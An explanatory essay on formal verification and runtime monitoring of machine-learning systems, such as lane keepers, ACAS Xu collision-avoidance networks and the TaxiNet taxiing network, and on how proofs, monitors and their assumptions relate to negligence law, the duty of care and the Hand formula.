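# Formal Verification and Runtime Monitoring of Machine-Learning Systems, and the Legal Duty of Care

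## Proof, monitoring and reasonable care: the basic ideas

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually by computer, to establish that a system has a stated property. Runtime monitoring means checking a system while it operates and stepping in when a condition fails. Both come from conventional hardware and software engineering, and researchers have been trying for about a decade to extend them to systems that contain machine learning. Negligence is the branch of private law under which someone who carelessly injures another person has to pay for the damage. Both techniques become relevant to negligence when a machine with learned parts hurts somebody and a court has to decide whether the people who built or operated it took enough care.

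A learning-enabled system has at least one component that was trained on data rather than programmed by hand. A car that keeps itself in its lane is a common example. A camera photographs the road, a neural network (a large mathematical function whose settings a computer adjusts until its outputs fit a set of examples) estimates where the lane markings are, and a conventional controller steers the car to match. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) gives the example of fog, where the network misjudges the lane's position and the car leaves the lane. The controller works correctly. Engineers can prove that it would keep the car safe if perception were perfect, but that proof does not cover a car that relies on the real network.

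### What testing can cover

No test programme could cover every picture that camera might deliver. For a greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible versions has over 24,000 digits. Ordinary software also has too many possible inputs to test them all, but its engineers normally have a specification, which states precisely what the system must or must not do and for which inputs. They can also choose tests that exercise each line of the program. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, explain why neither aid carries over well to machine learning. People use machine learning because they cannot program the function directly, so the training data takes the place of the specification. A neuron also lacks the clear meaning of a program variable, so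 a high score for how much of the network the tests exercised may have nothing to do with safety.

Testing can estimate how often a network will be wrong. Bensalem and colleagues define a network's error as the probability that it gives a wrong answer on an input it meets in use. If a network gets all of 3,000 pictures drawn at random from real driving right, standard statistics supports, with 95% confidence, an error rate below about one in a thousand. At thirty pictures a second, that rate would still allow a wrong answer about every half minute, though many of these errors would do no harm because the next picture arrives almost at once. The estimate also holds only for the kind of driving the sample came from. A team that collected its pictures in Arizona would learn little about how the network performs on December mornings in California's Central Valley, where fog is common.

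### Proofs and monitors

A test shows that the system behaved properly on the inputs somebody tried. A proof covers every input in a defined set, including those nobody thought to test. Engineers who use a monitor accept that a violation may occur and rely on an alarm when it does.

The statement to prove about a neural network N is usually that, for every input x in a set X, the output N(x) has some property φ. A verifier is a program that searches for a proof or a counterexample, though it sometimes runs out of time and finds neither. A reported proof is reliable only if the verifier is sound, meaning that everything it reports as proved is true. A common choice of φ is local robustness. For example, X might contain every image that differs from one road photograph by at most a tiny amount in each pixel, and φ might require the network's estimate of the lane position to stay within ten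 centimetres of its estimate for the original. A proof would cover an astronomically large number of images, but it would not show that the original estimate was right, and it would not cover thick fog, which changes the pixels by far more.

Size is also a problem. Bensalem and colleagues reported in 2023 that verifiers of this kind could handle either few neurons or few input dimensions changing at once. They concluded that existing work could not achieve provable guarantees for learning-enabled systems, and proposed proving statistical statements instead. That conclusion seems too sweeping for small networks with a handful of inputs, but it has held up better for large ones. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) still describe severe problems of scale and specification, and recommend proving properties of the components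 and interfaces around the network.

A runtime monitor is a component that checks a system's inputs, outputs or behaviour during operation and raises an alarm or triggers a response. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors for machine learning by what triggers them. Some check whether the system is within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds or tasks for which engineers designed it. Others flag inputs that look unlike the training data. A third kind tries to predict when the network will get a specific input wrong. The distinction matters because a network can handle a strange image correctly and fail on one that looks ordinary. For example, a visibility sensor would be a sensible guard against fog but useless on a clear day when old lane markings show through the new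 ones.

A monitor can miss a dangerous situation or intervene needlessly, and *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates monitors on both errors. The miss rate is the share of dangerous situations in which the monitor raises no alarm. Needless interventions matter because people will soon stop using a lane keeper that switches itself off at every shadow. An alarm must also trigger a response. In a design called run-time assurance, the monitor hands control to a simpler, trusted fallback while there is still time.

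### Three questions to ask of any guarantee

A phrase like "formally verified" or "continuously monitored" means little unless the reader knows which property it refers to, the conditions under which the claim holds, and the assumptions behind it.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give the clearest account of why assumptions carry so much of the weight. They separate an abstract guarantee, which is true of a model of the system, from an operational guarantee, which is true of the actual machine in its actual surroundings. Write m for the model, x for what the engineers had at design time (training data, for instance), w for the real system and e for the environment it meets. Their rule is then:

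(m, x) satisfies the abstract guarantee, and assumption A holds for (w, e, m, x) ⇒ (w, e) satisfies the operational guarantee.

The proof supplies the abstract guarantee. Whether assumption A holds depends on the actual roads, cameras and weather, so someone has to check it under those conditions.

Suppose a supplier advertises a verified lane keeper. The verified property might be that the wheels stay between the markings, which does not include avoiding a lorry stopped in the lane. The proof might cover only dry motorways, speeds between 60 and 130 km/h, and a car that starts near the middle of its lane. It might also assume that the network's estimate of the lane position is never wrong by more than twenty centimetres. If the estimate is wrong by a metre in fog and the car goes into the ditch, the theorem is still true, but it does not apply to that drive because its assumption about the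 estimate did not hold.

Engineers often leave this kind of assumption unwritten. Li and colleagues extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions from 104 papers from 2014 to 2024. Of the labels they gave the assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, and authors seldom stated their assumptions about the neural network itself. The survey team chose the papers partly for variety, so the exact percentages are not very reliable, but the gap is wide and lies in perception, where the car in fog fails. More rigorous proof checking does not close this gap. As *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) puts it, a checked step does not supply a legitimate specification or establish its premises about the environment.

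### Negligence for non-lawyers

In the United States and England, negligence is mostly judge-made law, and its details vary between American states. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) lists four things a claimant must prove, each as more likely than not: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, the defendant breached it by taking too little care, the breach caused an injury, and the injury is of a kind the law recognises, typically bodily harm or property damage. To prove causation, the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them was not too remote or unforeseeable. Reckless behaviour that injures nobody may lead to a fine, but it does not give rise to a negligence claim.

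The duty of care is the obligation to take reasonable care not to harm people whom one's conduct foreseeably puts at risk. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) stresses that a company owes this duty to all such people by default, with or without a contract. In most cases nobody disputes it. The standard of care, which people outside the law often confuse with the duty, is the amount of care the duty demands, and falling below it is the breach. Establishing that a carmaker has a duty of care therefore settles very little, because nearly all the arguments about proofs and monitors are about breach.

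Courts usually ask what a reasonably prudent person would have done in the defendant's position. Industry custom is evidence of that but does not settle the question. According to Choi, a developer could not plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, but a court would not expect the developer to use cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice. Proofs about large networks are still research. Monitors on quantities that a sensor can measure, such as speed or visibility, are long-established engineering, so a developer who left one out would have a harder time explaining why. Detectors meant to predict a network's mistakes fall somewhere between the two.

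The miss rate also matters for causation. Suppose the injured passenger's only complaint is that the car had no fog monitor, and the best one available catches four failures in ten. On that figure alone, the monitor would probably not have prevented the crash. The legal test is what would probably have happened, so the developer may win even if it was careless. Choi gives much less credit to the defence that the system's behaviour was too unpredictable to foresee. A developer who releases a volatile system without proper controls is likely to remain responsible if the general type of harm was foreseeable, even if the exact manner of it was not.

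### The Hand formula and the dispute over it

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a pier in New York after men from a tug had adjusted her lines. She drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in her, and she sank. Tugs close by had pumps and could have kept her afloat had anyone been aboard to notice the leak, but the bargee, whose job was to look after her, had gone ashore the evening before. The court had to decide whether his absence should cost the barge's owner part of its compensation. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, answered with three quantities: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

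B < P × L,

in other words if the precaution would have cost less than the loss one should expect without it.

Weil refines the formula in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*. Since few precautions eliminate a risk entirely, P must be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm. This version fits monitors well, because a high miss rate reduces P, and needless interventions count toward B along with the price of the sensor.

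Judges cite the Hand formula much less often than its fame suggests. Hand put no figures into it in 1947. He held only that it was fair to require a bargee to be aboard during daylight working hours unless he had some excuse. Two years later, in *Moisan v. Loftus*, a case about a truck that skidded on ice, Hand (1949) wrote that care is the only factor that can ever be quantified, and often even that can't be. He called all such attempts at calculation "illusory", useful at most for drawing attention to whichever factor decides the case.

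Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, makes the fullest case that the formula does not describe the law. Hand mentioned the test in eleven opinions but, on Wright's reading, never used it to decide whether someone was negligent. Standard jury instructions almost never contain it. Federal appeals courts cited *Carroll Towing* fifty-seven times between 1947 and July 2002, and twenty-five of those citations came from the Seventh Circuit after Richard Posner, the formula's leading academic advocate, became a judge there. Wright also objects to the formula on moral grounds. Most people do not think a company may expose strangers to a substantial risk merely because it stands to gain more than they stand to lose, and he argues that courts do not think so either.

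Weil has his own criticisms of the formula and grants that courts can rarely estimate its three quantities. He defends it as the ideal that vaguer tests of reasonableness approximate, because a reasonable person weighs risks to others roughly as she weighs risks to herself. Citation counts cannot refute that, since a judge can weigh the burden of a precaution against the risk without naming the case. But Wright also cites studies of the decisions themselves, in which this kind of balancing rarely explained who won, and his account of what courts do is more convincing. The formula is most defensible in the modest role Hand left it in 1949, as a prompt to ask which precaution was missing, how much it would have helped and how burdensome it would have been.

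Machine learning raises a further doubt. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin argues that B is largely undefined for opaque networks, because nobody can say what it would take to debug billions of parameters. Htin predicts that courts will therefore slide into hindsight and infer from an accident that somebody failed to take a precaution. That worry is fair, but B is hardest to define when the supposed precaution is "make the network never fail". If a claimant points to a particular omission, such as a monitor the developer left out or a fog test it skipped, a court can estimate what that precaution would have cost.

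### Who owes the duty, and what lies outside negligence

Several parties may owe a duty of care over the same car: the developer that trained the network, the manufacturer that built it into the vehicle, the deployer, such as a taxi company, that put the vehicle into service, and the operator who sat behind the wheel or watched a screen. The car itself owes no duty, because it is not a legal person. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, confirmed this for English law in a statement summarised in Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). An employer or a hospital can be liable without being careless itself, where the law does not let it delegate the duty to protect its workers or patients. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce as finding it "highly likely" that a developer,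 a deployer or both would be liable for harm from a system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The statement does not bind any court, and few cases have tested it. In the United States, the American Law Institute approved a project called *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* in October 2024, which was still at the draft stage in June 2026.

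Under product liability, a manufacturer may have to pay for harm caused by a defective product. In many legal systems the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, although van der Merwe and colleagues describe the American version as a mixture of strict and negligence-like rules. Regulation sets requirements in advance, and an authority can enforce them before anyone gets hurt. A company that meets those requirements can still lose a negligence case, because courts typically treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient.

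### A proof about a system, a judgment about people

A proof concerns a system, whereas negligence concerns whether people acted reasonably. Choi wants the law to focus more on how people design, test and maintain these systems, and complains that most AI policy focuses on the technology. A developer with a valid proof may still have been careless, for example if the proof assumes clear weather but the car is on sale in a foggy region. A developer may also have taken reasonable care without any proof, because no verifier could handle its network and it tested widely, fitted a monitor and kept the car to roads for which it had good evidence.

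Witnesses can then be asked who chose the property to be proved, whether anyone compared the conditions in the proof with the roads where customers drive, and who checked the assumptions and whether they checked again after the last software update. It remains open how much a proof should count in a developer's favour when the answers are poor, and whether a court should infer carelessness from the lack of a proof.

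## Proving properties of a neural network that advises pilots (ACAS Xu)

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks one other aircraft, called the intruder, and advises a remote pilot whether to turn the pilot's own aircraft, called the ownship. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing to succeed the system that large airliners carry today. The designers of ACAS Xu computed the best advisory in advance for an enormous number of situations and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Aircraft computers have far less memory than that; one current flight management computer has 512 megabytes (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*). Researchers therefore trained neural networks that imitate the table and take up less than 3 megabytes.

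Those networks, an early prototype, became the standard test case for formal verification of machine learning. ACAS Xu is close to the best case for proving properties of a learned component, because each network takes in only five numbers, whereas a camera delivers thousands of pixels, and because engineers can say in advance what good advice looks like in many situations.

### The networks and one of their properties

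ACAS Xu uses 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network takes the distance ρ and direction θ to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the ownship's, and the two speeds v_own and v_int. These inputs pass through six layers of fifty artificial neurons, 300 in all, to produce five scores. One score is for "clear of conflict", meaning the aircraft can hold its course. The other four are for weak left and right turns, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns, at 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

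Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties for these networks, and other researchers still use them. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. In that situation "clear of conflict" must never have the lowest score. With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, the property is that for every input with

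1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

the scores satisfy

min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right) < y_clear of conflict.

The formula covers infinitely many situations, but only within a small region. That region spans 300 feet of distance, while the system operates out to 60,760 feet. Angles run from −π to π, so the condition ψ ≥ 3.10 includes intruders that point slightly to one side of head-on but not to the other. The formula also requires only some turn, so a network that always chose the worse direction would satisfy it.

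### Case splits and the Reluplex solver

Each neuron computes a weighted sum z of the numbers it receives and passes on max(0, z), a function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A neuron is active if it passes on z unchanged and inactive if it passes on zero. Fixing every neuron as active or inactive makes the whole network a linear function, and linear programming, a standard method, can then quickly check whether any input in the region breaks the property. But 300 neurons can have up to 2^300 combinations of active and inactive, a number with 91 digits.

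For property 3, a counterexample would be an input in the region that gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. A verifier proves the property by ruling out a counterexample in every combination. Katz and colleagues showed that this task is NP-complete by converting any instance of a logic problem known to be hard into a question about a network. A method that is fast on every network is therefore very unlikely to exist, but real networks may be easier to verify than the worst case.

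Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, extends the simplex method for linear programming. It treats a neuron's input and output as separate variables, which can temporarily violate the neuron's activation function, and repairs these violations one by one. It splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive, only after repairing the same neuron five times. Each split narrows the range of values that other neurons can take, which often forces them into one mode. The team often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons fixed the modes of all the others.

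Reluplex proved property 3 on all 42 networks tested with only 52,080 splits, in just under eight hours altogether. On a set of eight simple problems about these networks, with four hours allowed for each, the best general-purpose solver solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

The solver was still slow or ran out of time on large regions. Proving property 6, which requires one network to advise "clear of conflict" for distant intruders, took about fifty hours. Property 1, which limits one score when the intruder is far away and slow, took a total of more than four and a half days for 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on four more. It also ran out of time on property 7, which covers the full range of distances, angles and speeds for one network.

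### Bounds and branch-and-bound

Newer tools rely less on exact case analysis and more on bounds, which are quick to compute and always err on the safe side. A small example shows how they work. Take

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1,

and suppose the task is to prove that y ≤ 1.5. The function is simply the size of x without its sign, so its true maximum is 1. A verifier has to get there from the two neurons.

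Interval bounds track the lowest and highest value each neuron can produce. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so y ≤ 2. This bound is true but too weak to prove the property, because the calculation allows both neurons to reach 1 at the same time, even though one reaches 1 only when x = 1 and the other only when x = −1.

Linear relaxation keeps track of x. If a neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

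ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Here l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two inequalities cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property.

Splitting at x = 0 also works, even with plain intervals. When x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron gives zero and the first gives at most 1. When x is between −1 and 0, the first gives zero and the second gives at most 1, so y ≤ 1 in both halves.

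Linear bounds are not always tight enough to prove a property. The function ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) has a maximum of 0.5 on the same range, but the best linear bounds of this kind only prove that it is at most 0.75. To prove a limit of 0.6, a tool must split the range. One split, at x = 0, lowers the bound to exactly 0.5.

Branch-and-bound combines these steps. The tool computes a bound for the whole region, and if that bound does not prove the property, it divides the region, either by halving the range of an input or by fixing the mode of a neuron. It discards every part where the bound proves the property and divides the others again. Most tools also search directly for counterexamples, since a single one disproves the property. α,β-CROWN, which won the main verification competition in both 2025 and 2026, computes bounds on graphics processors and adjusts the slopes of its lines to make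 the bounds as tight as it can.

### From days to seconds

That competition, VNN-COMP, has run every year since 2020. Tools answer the same questions on rented machines of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools. The ACAS Xu part has 186 questions: properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. Each tool had 116 seconds per question. Three tools answered all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. α,β-CROWN took about two seconds each on most of the first 45 questions, all of which ended in proofs.

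Faster hardware explains part of the gain, but the methods matter too. A deliberately simple tool in the competition, which computes linear bounds and never splits, completed only 54 of the 139 proofs.

In the Hand formula for a developer's duty of care, the change lowers the burden of taking precautions. In 2017 a developer could fairly have said that a proof might take days and might never finish. For a network of this size, running the check now costs almost nothing, and the main expense is the time engineers spend writing properties worth checking. That does not make verification an industry custom. Most of the tools come from university groups, so Choi's allowance for techniques that are still research may apply. But a developer of a small, safety-critical network would now find it hard to argue that verification was too expensive.

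### Where the proofs run out

ACAS Xu is easy to verify partly because its networks have only five inputs. A tool can repeatedly halve a five-dimensional region and soon reach pieces small enough for tight bounds. Image networks have thousands of inputs, and researchers usually check them only for local robustness, which means that the answer stays the same under small changes to one chosen image. Even on an ACAS Xu network, the time needed to check local robustness rises steeply with δ, the largest change allowed in any input. At one test point, Reluplex took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1.

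The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters. Each of the 18 properties to be proved about it concerns one chosen photograph and allows changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image. α,β-CROWN proved all 18. Size alone is less of a barrier than it was, but each proof covers only its own photograph.

Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify. The competition includes two that classify small images. Their creators kept them tiny, with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. The questions allow each colour value to change by at most one step out of 255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 within the limit of 100 seconds each. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, which would be a big advance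 but needs confirmation. ACT drew penalties elsewhere in the competition. The creators had also removed almost every question with a known counterexample, and they warn that the set may fail to expose unsound tools.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change would alter the answer. Standard accuracy counts all correct answers, with or without a proof. One competition network, trained for robustness on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, has a standard accuracy of 83.54%. Its certified accuracy is 66.04% when each colour value may change by up to 2/255 of its full range. The verifier timed out after 1,000 seconds on 6.58% of the images, so at least 10.9 points of the 17.5-point gap come from images that the network misclassifies after some allowed change.

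Timeouts can make networks hard to compare. A wider version of the same network has a higher standard accuracy, 85.37%, and a lower certified accuracy, 60.28%, but the verifier timed out on 14.33% of its images. If all of those cases were provable, the wider network would be the more robust one. These figures therefore don't show which network is better, and a developer who chose by certified accuracy alone might pick the one that is easier to verify rather than more robust.

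### When a "proved" verdict is wrong

Verifiers are complicated programs and can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues count the answers in the main part of the 2026 competition that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. There were 955 from a new tool called Agate, 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum, 14 from SuperSimple, 10 from ACT, 2 from SobolBox, and one each from CORA and α,β-CROWN. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out. The counts combine errors of very different importance. A false proof could put an unsafe network into an aircraft, while an unsupported claim that a property fails may waste an engineer's time.

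The count may also be too low, because the organisers accept a proof unless some tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof passes if no tool finds one. To catch these, the competition includes networks built from logic puzzles with known answers, and others with hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. The single penalty for α,β-CROWN came from the hidden counterexamples. One penalty in 3,164 answered questions is a good record, but a single false proof would matter if it concerned the network on board the aircraft.

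Some tools are designed to provide less than a proof. SobolBox samples a network at many points, looks for its extreme values, and reports that a property holds if those values stay within the limits. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox gave 115 of them on ACAS Xu. A buyer who read only the word "verified" in a safety report could not tell such a verdict from a mathematical proof.

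Rounding is a subtler problem, because proofs about networks usually assume exact arithmetic, while computers store most numbers only approximately. Reluplex can take millions of steps, so Katz and colleagues had it measure the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and restore its equations when the error grew too large. They acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. There is still a trade-off between speed and exactness. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), includes a description of the French tool PyRAT as sound under floating-point arithmetic. The 2026 description limits that claim to ordinary processors, and that year PyRAT's team ran it on a machine with a graphics processor.

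Rounding can make two opposite answers both look right. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small amount, so one tool could prove a property while another produced an acceptable counterexample to it. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to meet the limits exactly. If its output misses them by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the result to overrule another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on how the machine runs the network. The aircraft's computer may also round differently, which is a good reason to prove a property with some margin.

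### Proof certificates

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claim of proof can be checked comparably only if the tool also produces a proof certificate, which is a record of its reasoning that another program can check. In the small example above, the certificate would contain the inequalities ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2, with an instruction to add them. The checker would confirm each inequality and add them to get y ≤ 1, which proves that y can never exceed 1.5.

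For a real network, the certificate would list every split and, for every final case, the inequalities that rule out a counterexample and the number to multiply each one by before adding them. It might be very long, but each step is simple arithmetic. A short program can check it with exact fractions, so nobody has to trust the far larger program that found the proof. Such checking matters more as AI systems start to write verifiers. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026 and answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions without a penalty, was largely written by the coding tool Claude Code over two months.

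In 2017, Katz and colleagues named checkable proofs as future work. Ladner and colleagues point to growing research on them but still describe a rule requiring them as a longer-term goal. Such a proof would be useful in a lawsuit because the claimant's expert could check it without relying on the developer's software, but it would not help if the developer had proved the wrong property.

### Wrong and incomplete specifications

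For ACAS Xu, Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The researchers then decided that the networks were behaving acceptably, because they have a strong tendency to repeat the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away, so the fault was in the property. Property 8 also failed, but its counterexample confirmed that the network disagreed with the original table, which the team planned to fix by retraining.

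Even a well-known property can change its meaning as researchers restate it. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes property 2 as forbidding "clear of conflict" from being the best advisory, although that is the advice one would normally want for a distant, slow intruder. The paper's method is useful for negligence law because it puts upper and lower limits on the probability of a violation, while an ordinary verifier reports only whether one exists. But that probability depends on the assumed mix of situations, and it is of little use if the property forbids the wrong outcome.

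An alternative to a short and possibly arbitrary list of properties is to use the whole table as the specification. Christensen and colleagues do this with what they call safety nets. They run the network at every point of the table's grid and store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the system checks these exceptions first and uses the network only if it finds no match. Their best networks reproduce at least 97% of the entries, and for horizontal advice the combined system is almost a thousand times smaller than the table.

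This is a stronger guarantee than ten properties, and it fits the European aviation safety regulator's request for evidence across all the conditions a system is designed for. But Christensen and colleagues tested simplified, open-source versions of the system, and the full ones can be up to ten thousand times larger. Their check covers the grid points, while real aircraft also fly between them. An earlier version of the method covered continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and aircraft at the same height. Also, a network that agrees perfectly with the table will repeat any bad advice the table contains.

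### From good advice to aircraft that stay apart

Even if the verifier is sound and property 3 is true, the aircraft may still come dangerously close. At the speeds in property 3, two aircraft flying head-on approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so from 1,800 feet they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the ownship sideways by little more than 20 feet in that time. ACAS Xu researchers count it as a near mid-air collision when aircraft at the same height come within 500 feet of each other. So if the aircraft are at the same height, every situation that property 3 covers ends in a near mid-air collision, whatever the network advises.

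The property describes one run of the network. In flight, the network runs every second. Each advisory changes where the aircraft are at the next run, and the next advisory may reverse the last. Engineers call this a closed loop. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) argues that a safety guarantee must therefore account for the aircraft's motion. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that no one had yet proved that the ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions from every starting position.

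In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examine whether the system is safe under generous assumptions. They assume that the sensors are perfect, the ownship obeys every advisory at once, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. Real conditions would be much harder, but the system should at least be safe under these.

Bak and Tran's method works backwards from every possible near mid-air collision, calculating where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. It rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid to keep the number of situations finite, then runs the networks to see which of the earlier situations would have produced the advisory that leads to the collision. It repeats this second by second, building chains of situations that end in a collision. If every chain stops before reaching back to a point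 where the intruder is still out of range, the rounded system is safe. If a chain does reach such a point, the system can fail, and Bak and Tran then replay the encounter on the original networks without rounding.

They usually found such a failure in less than a minute. In one case, a fast intruder came into range and the network advised a turn at once, but the ownship was too slow to get clear. In a more troubling case, the intruder was approaching from behind and the ownship was already moving out of its path when the system turned the ownship back into it. In a third, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle given to the network jumped from −π to π, although the intruder's direction had hardly changed.

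These networks belong to the same family as the ones tested for property 3 in 2017, all of which satisfied it. The two results are consistent because a sequence of advisories can be unsafe even when each advisory satisfies the property.

Bak and Tran did prove safety in narrower conditions. Under their assumptions, the rounded system avoids every near mid-air collision if the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes. But those speeds are close to the speed of sound, and few unmanned aircraft fly so fast. When they tested 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found a failure in the original system at 964. The proof also covers only a system that rounds its inputs in the same way, so a manufacturer would have to build the rounding into the product.

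Random testing would have been a poor substitute for formal verification. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, the same number used to evaluate the original networks. When both aircraft were at the same height, a batch averaged about 17 near mid-air collisions, mostly with a very fast intruder and a slow ownship. When the aircraft were at different heights and closing vertically, there was roughly one near mid-air collision in every fourteen batches. None of the simulations came near the failure at 964 feet per second.

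*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) connects the network's advice to the aircraft's motion in another way. It builds on an earlier proof about which vertical manoeuvres keep two aircraft apart. Once engineers have such a set of safe manoeuvres, they can check that the network always chooses from it, without simulating the flight and the network together, and the result holds for unlimited time. The property they prove concerns only the network, but it is useful because it was derived from the way aircraft move. It therefore depends on the earlier proof's assumptions, including any about pilots and intruders.

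The encounter from behind is the hardest one for a developer to defend in a negligence claim. Designers commonly judge collision-avoidance systems by comparing the number of near mid-air collisions with and without the system over many simulated flights. As Bak and Tran point out, a system can do well on that measure and still cause a collision that would not otherwise have happened. A good average is relevant to whether releasing the system was reasonable, but it would not help the developer on causation if the ownship had been moving clear until the system turned it back. The claimant would then ask why nobody ran a search that usually finds a failure in less than a minute, and a list of verified properties would not answer that question.

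## Steering an aircraft on the ground by camera

TaxiNet is an experimental neural network that Boeing developed to keep aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. Its input is a colour photograph of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, compared with five numbers for each ACAS Xu network. From each photograph it estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres (the cross-track error) and the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline (the heading error). A conventional controller uses these two estimates to steer back towards the line, and the camera takes the next picture after the aircraft has moved.

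Safety requirements are easy to write for the aircraft but much harder to write for the network. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline, because beyond that it leaves the taxiway, and it must never point more than 35 degrees away from the line, because it would then be hard to manoeuvre.

### Why nobody can specify a correct image

Let s be the aircraft's true position and heading, and let e be everything else that affects the picture, such as the light, the weather and skid marks on the concrete. Write c(s, e) for the picture the camera takes and N for the network. Engineers would like to prove that

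for every s and every e, N(c(s, e)) is close to s.

A verifier needs a mathematical description of c to work on this. For ACAS Xu, a range for each of the five inputs was enough. Here the description would have to specify exactly which arrangements of pixels a camera could record from, for example, two metres left of a taxiway's centreline. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) reports that there is no established method for modelling the range of real images a system might encounter. Local robustness does not solve the problem, because it covers only tiny changes to an existing photograph.

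Researchers have found two main ways to avoid this problem. They can replace the camera with a program that generates images and prove properties of that program and the network together, or they can measure how often the network is wrong without trying to describe the images.

### A generator in place of the camera

Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) took the first approach in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. (Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex, is a different researcher.) The team studied a network smaller than TaxiNet that does the same job, for a simulated Cessna rolling down a runway at 5 metres per second. They trained a generative adversarial network on 10,000 simulator images from one 200-metre stretch of runway so that it could produce similar images.

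The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent whatever else varies in the image, such as how much of a centreline dash is in view. Its image goes directly into the steering network, so the two form a single network with four inputs, which is small enough for the verifiers that researchers use on ACAS Xu.

The team divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering commands that the joined network could give. The team then computed a set of cells containing every cell the aircraft could reach next, which may also include some it could not reach, and looked for chains of cells that lead off the runway. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting point across the runway's width, as long as its initial heading error is reasonably small. If it starts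 within 10 degrees of the runway's direction, it settles near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

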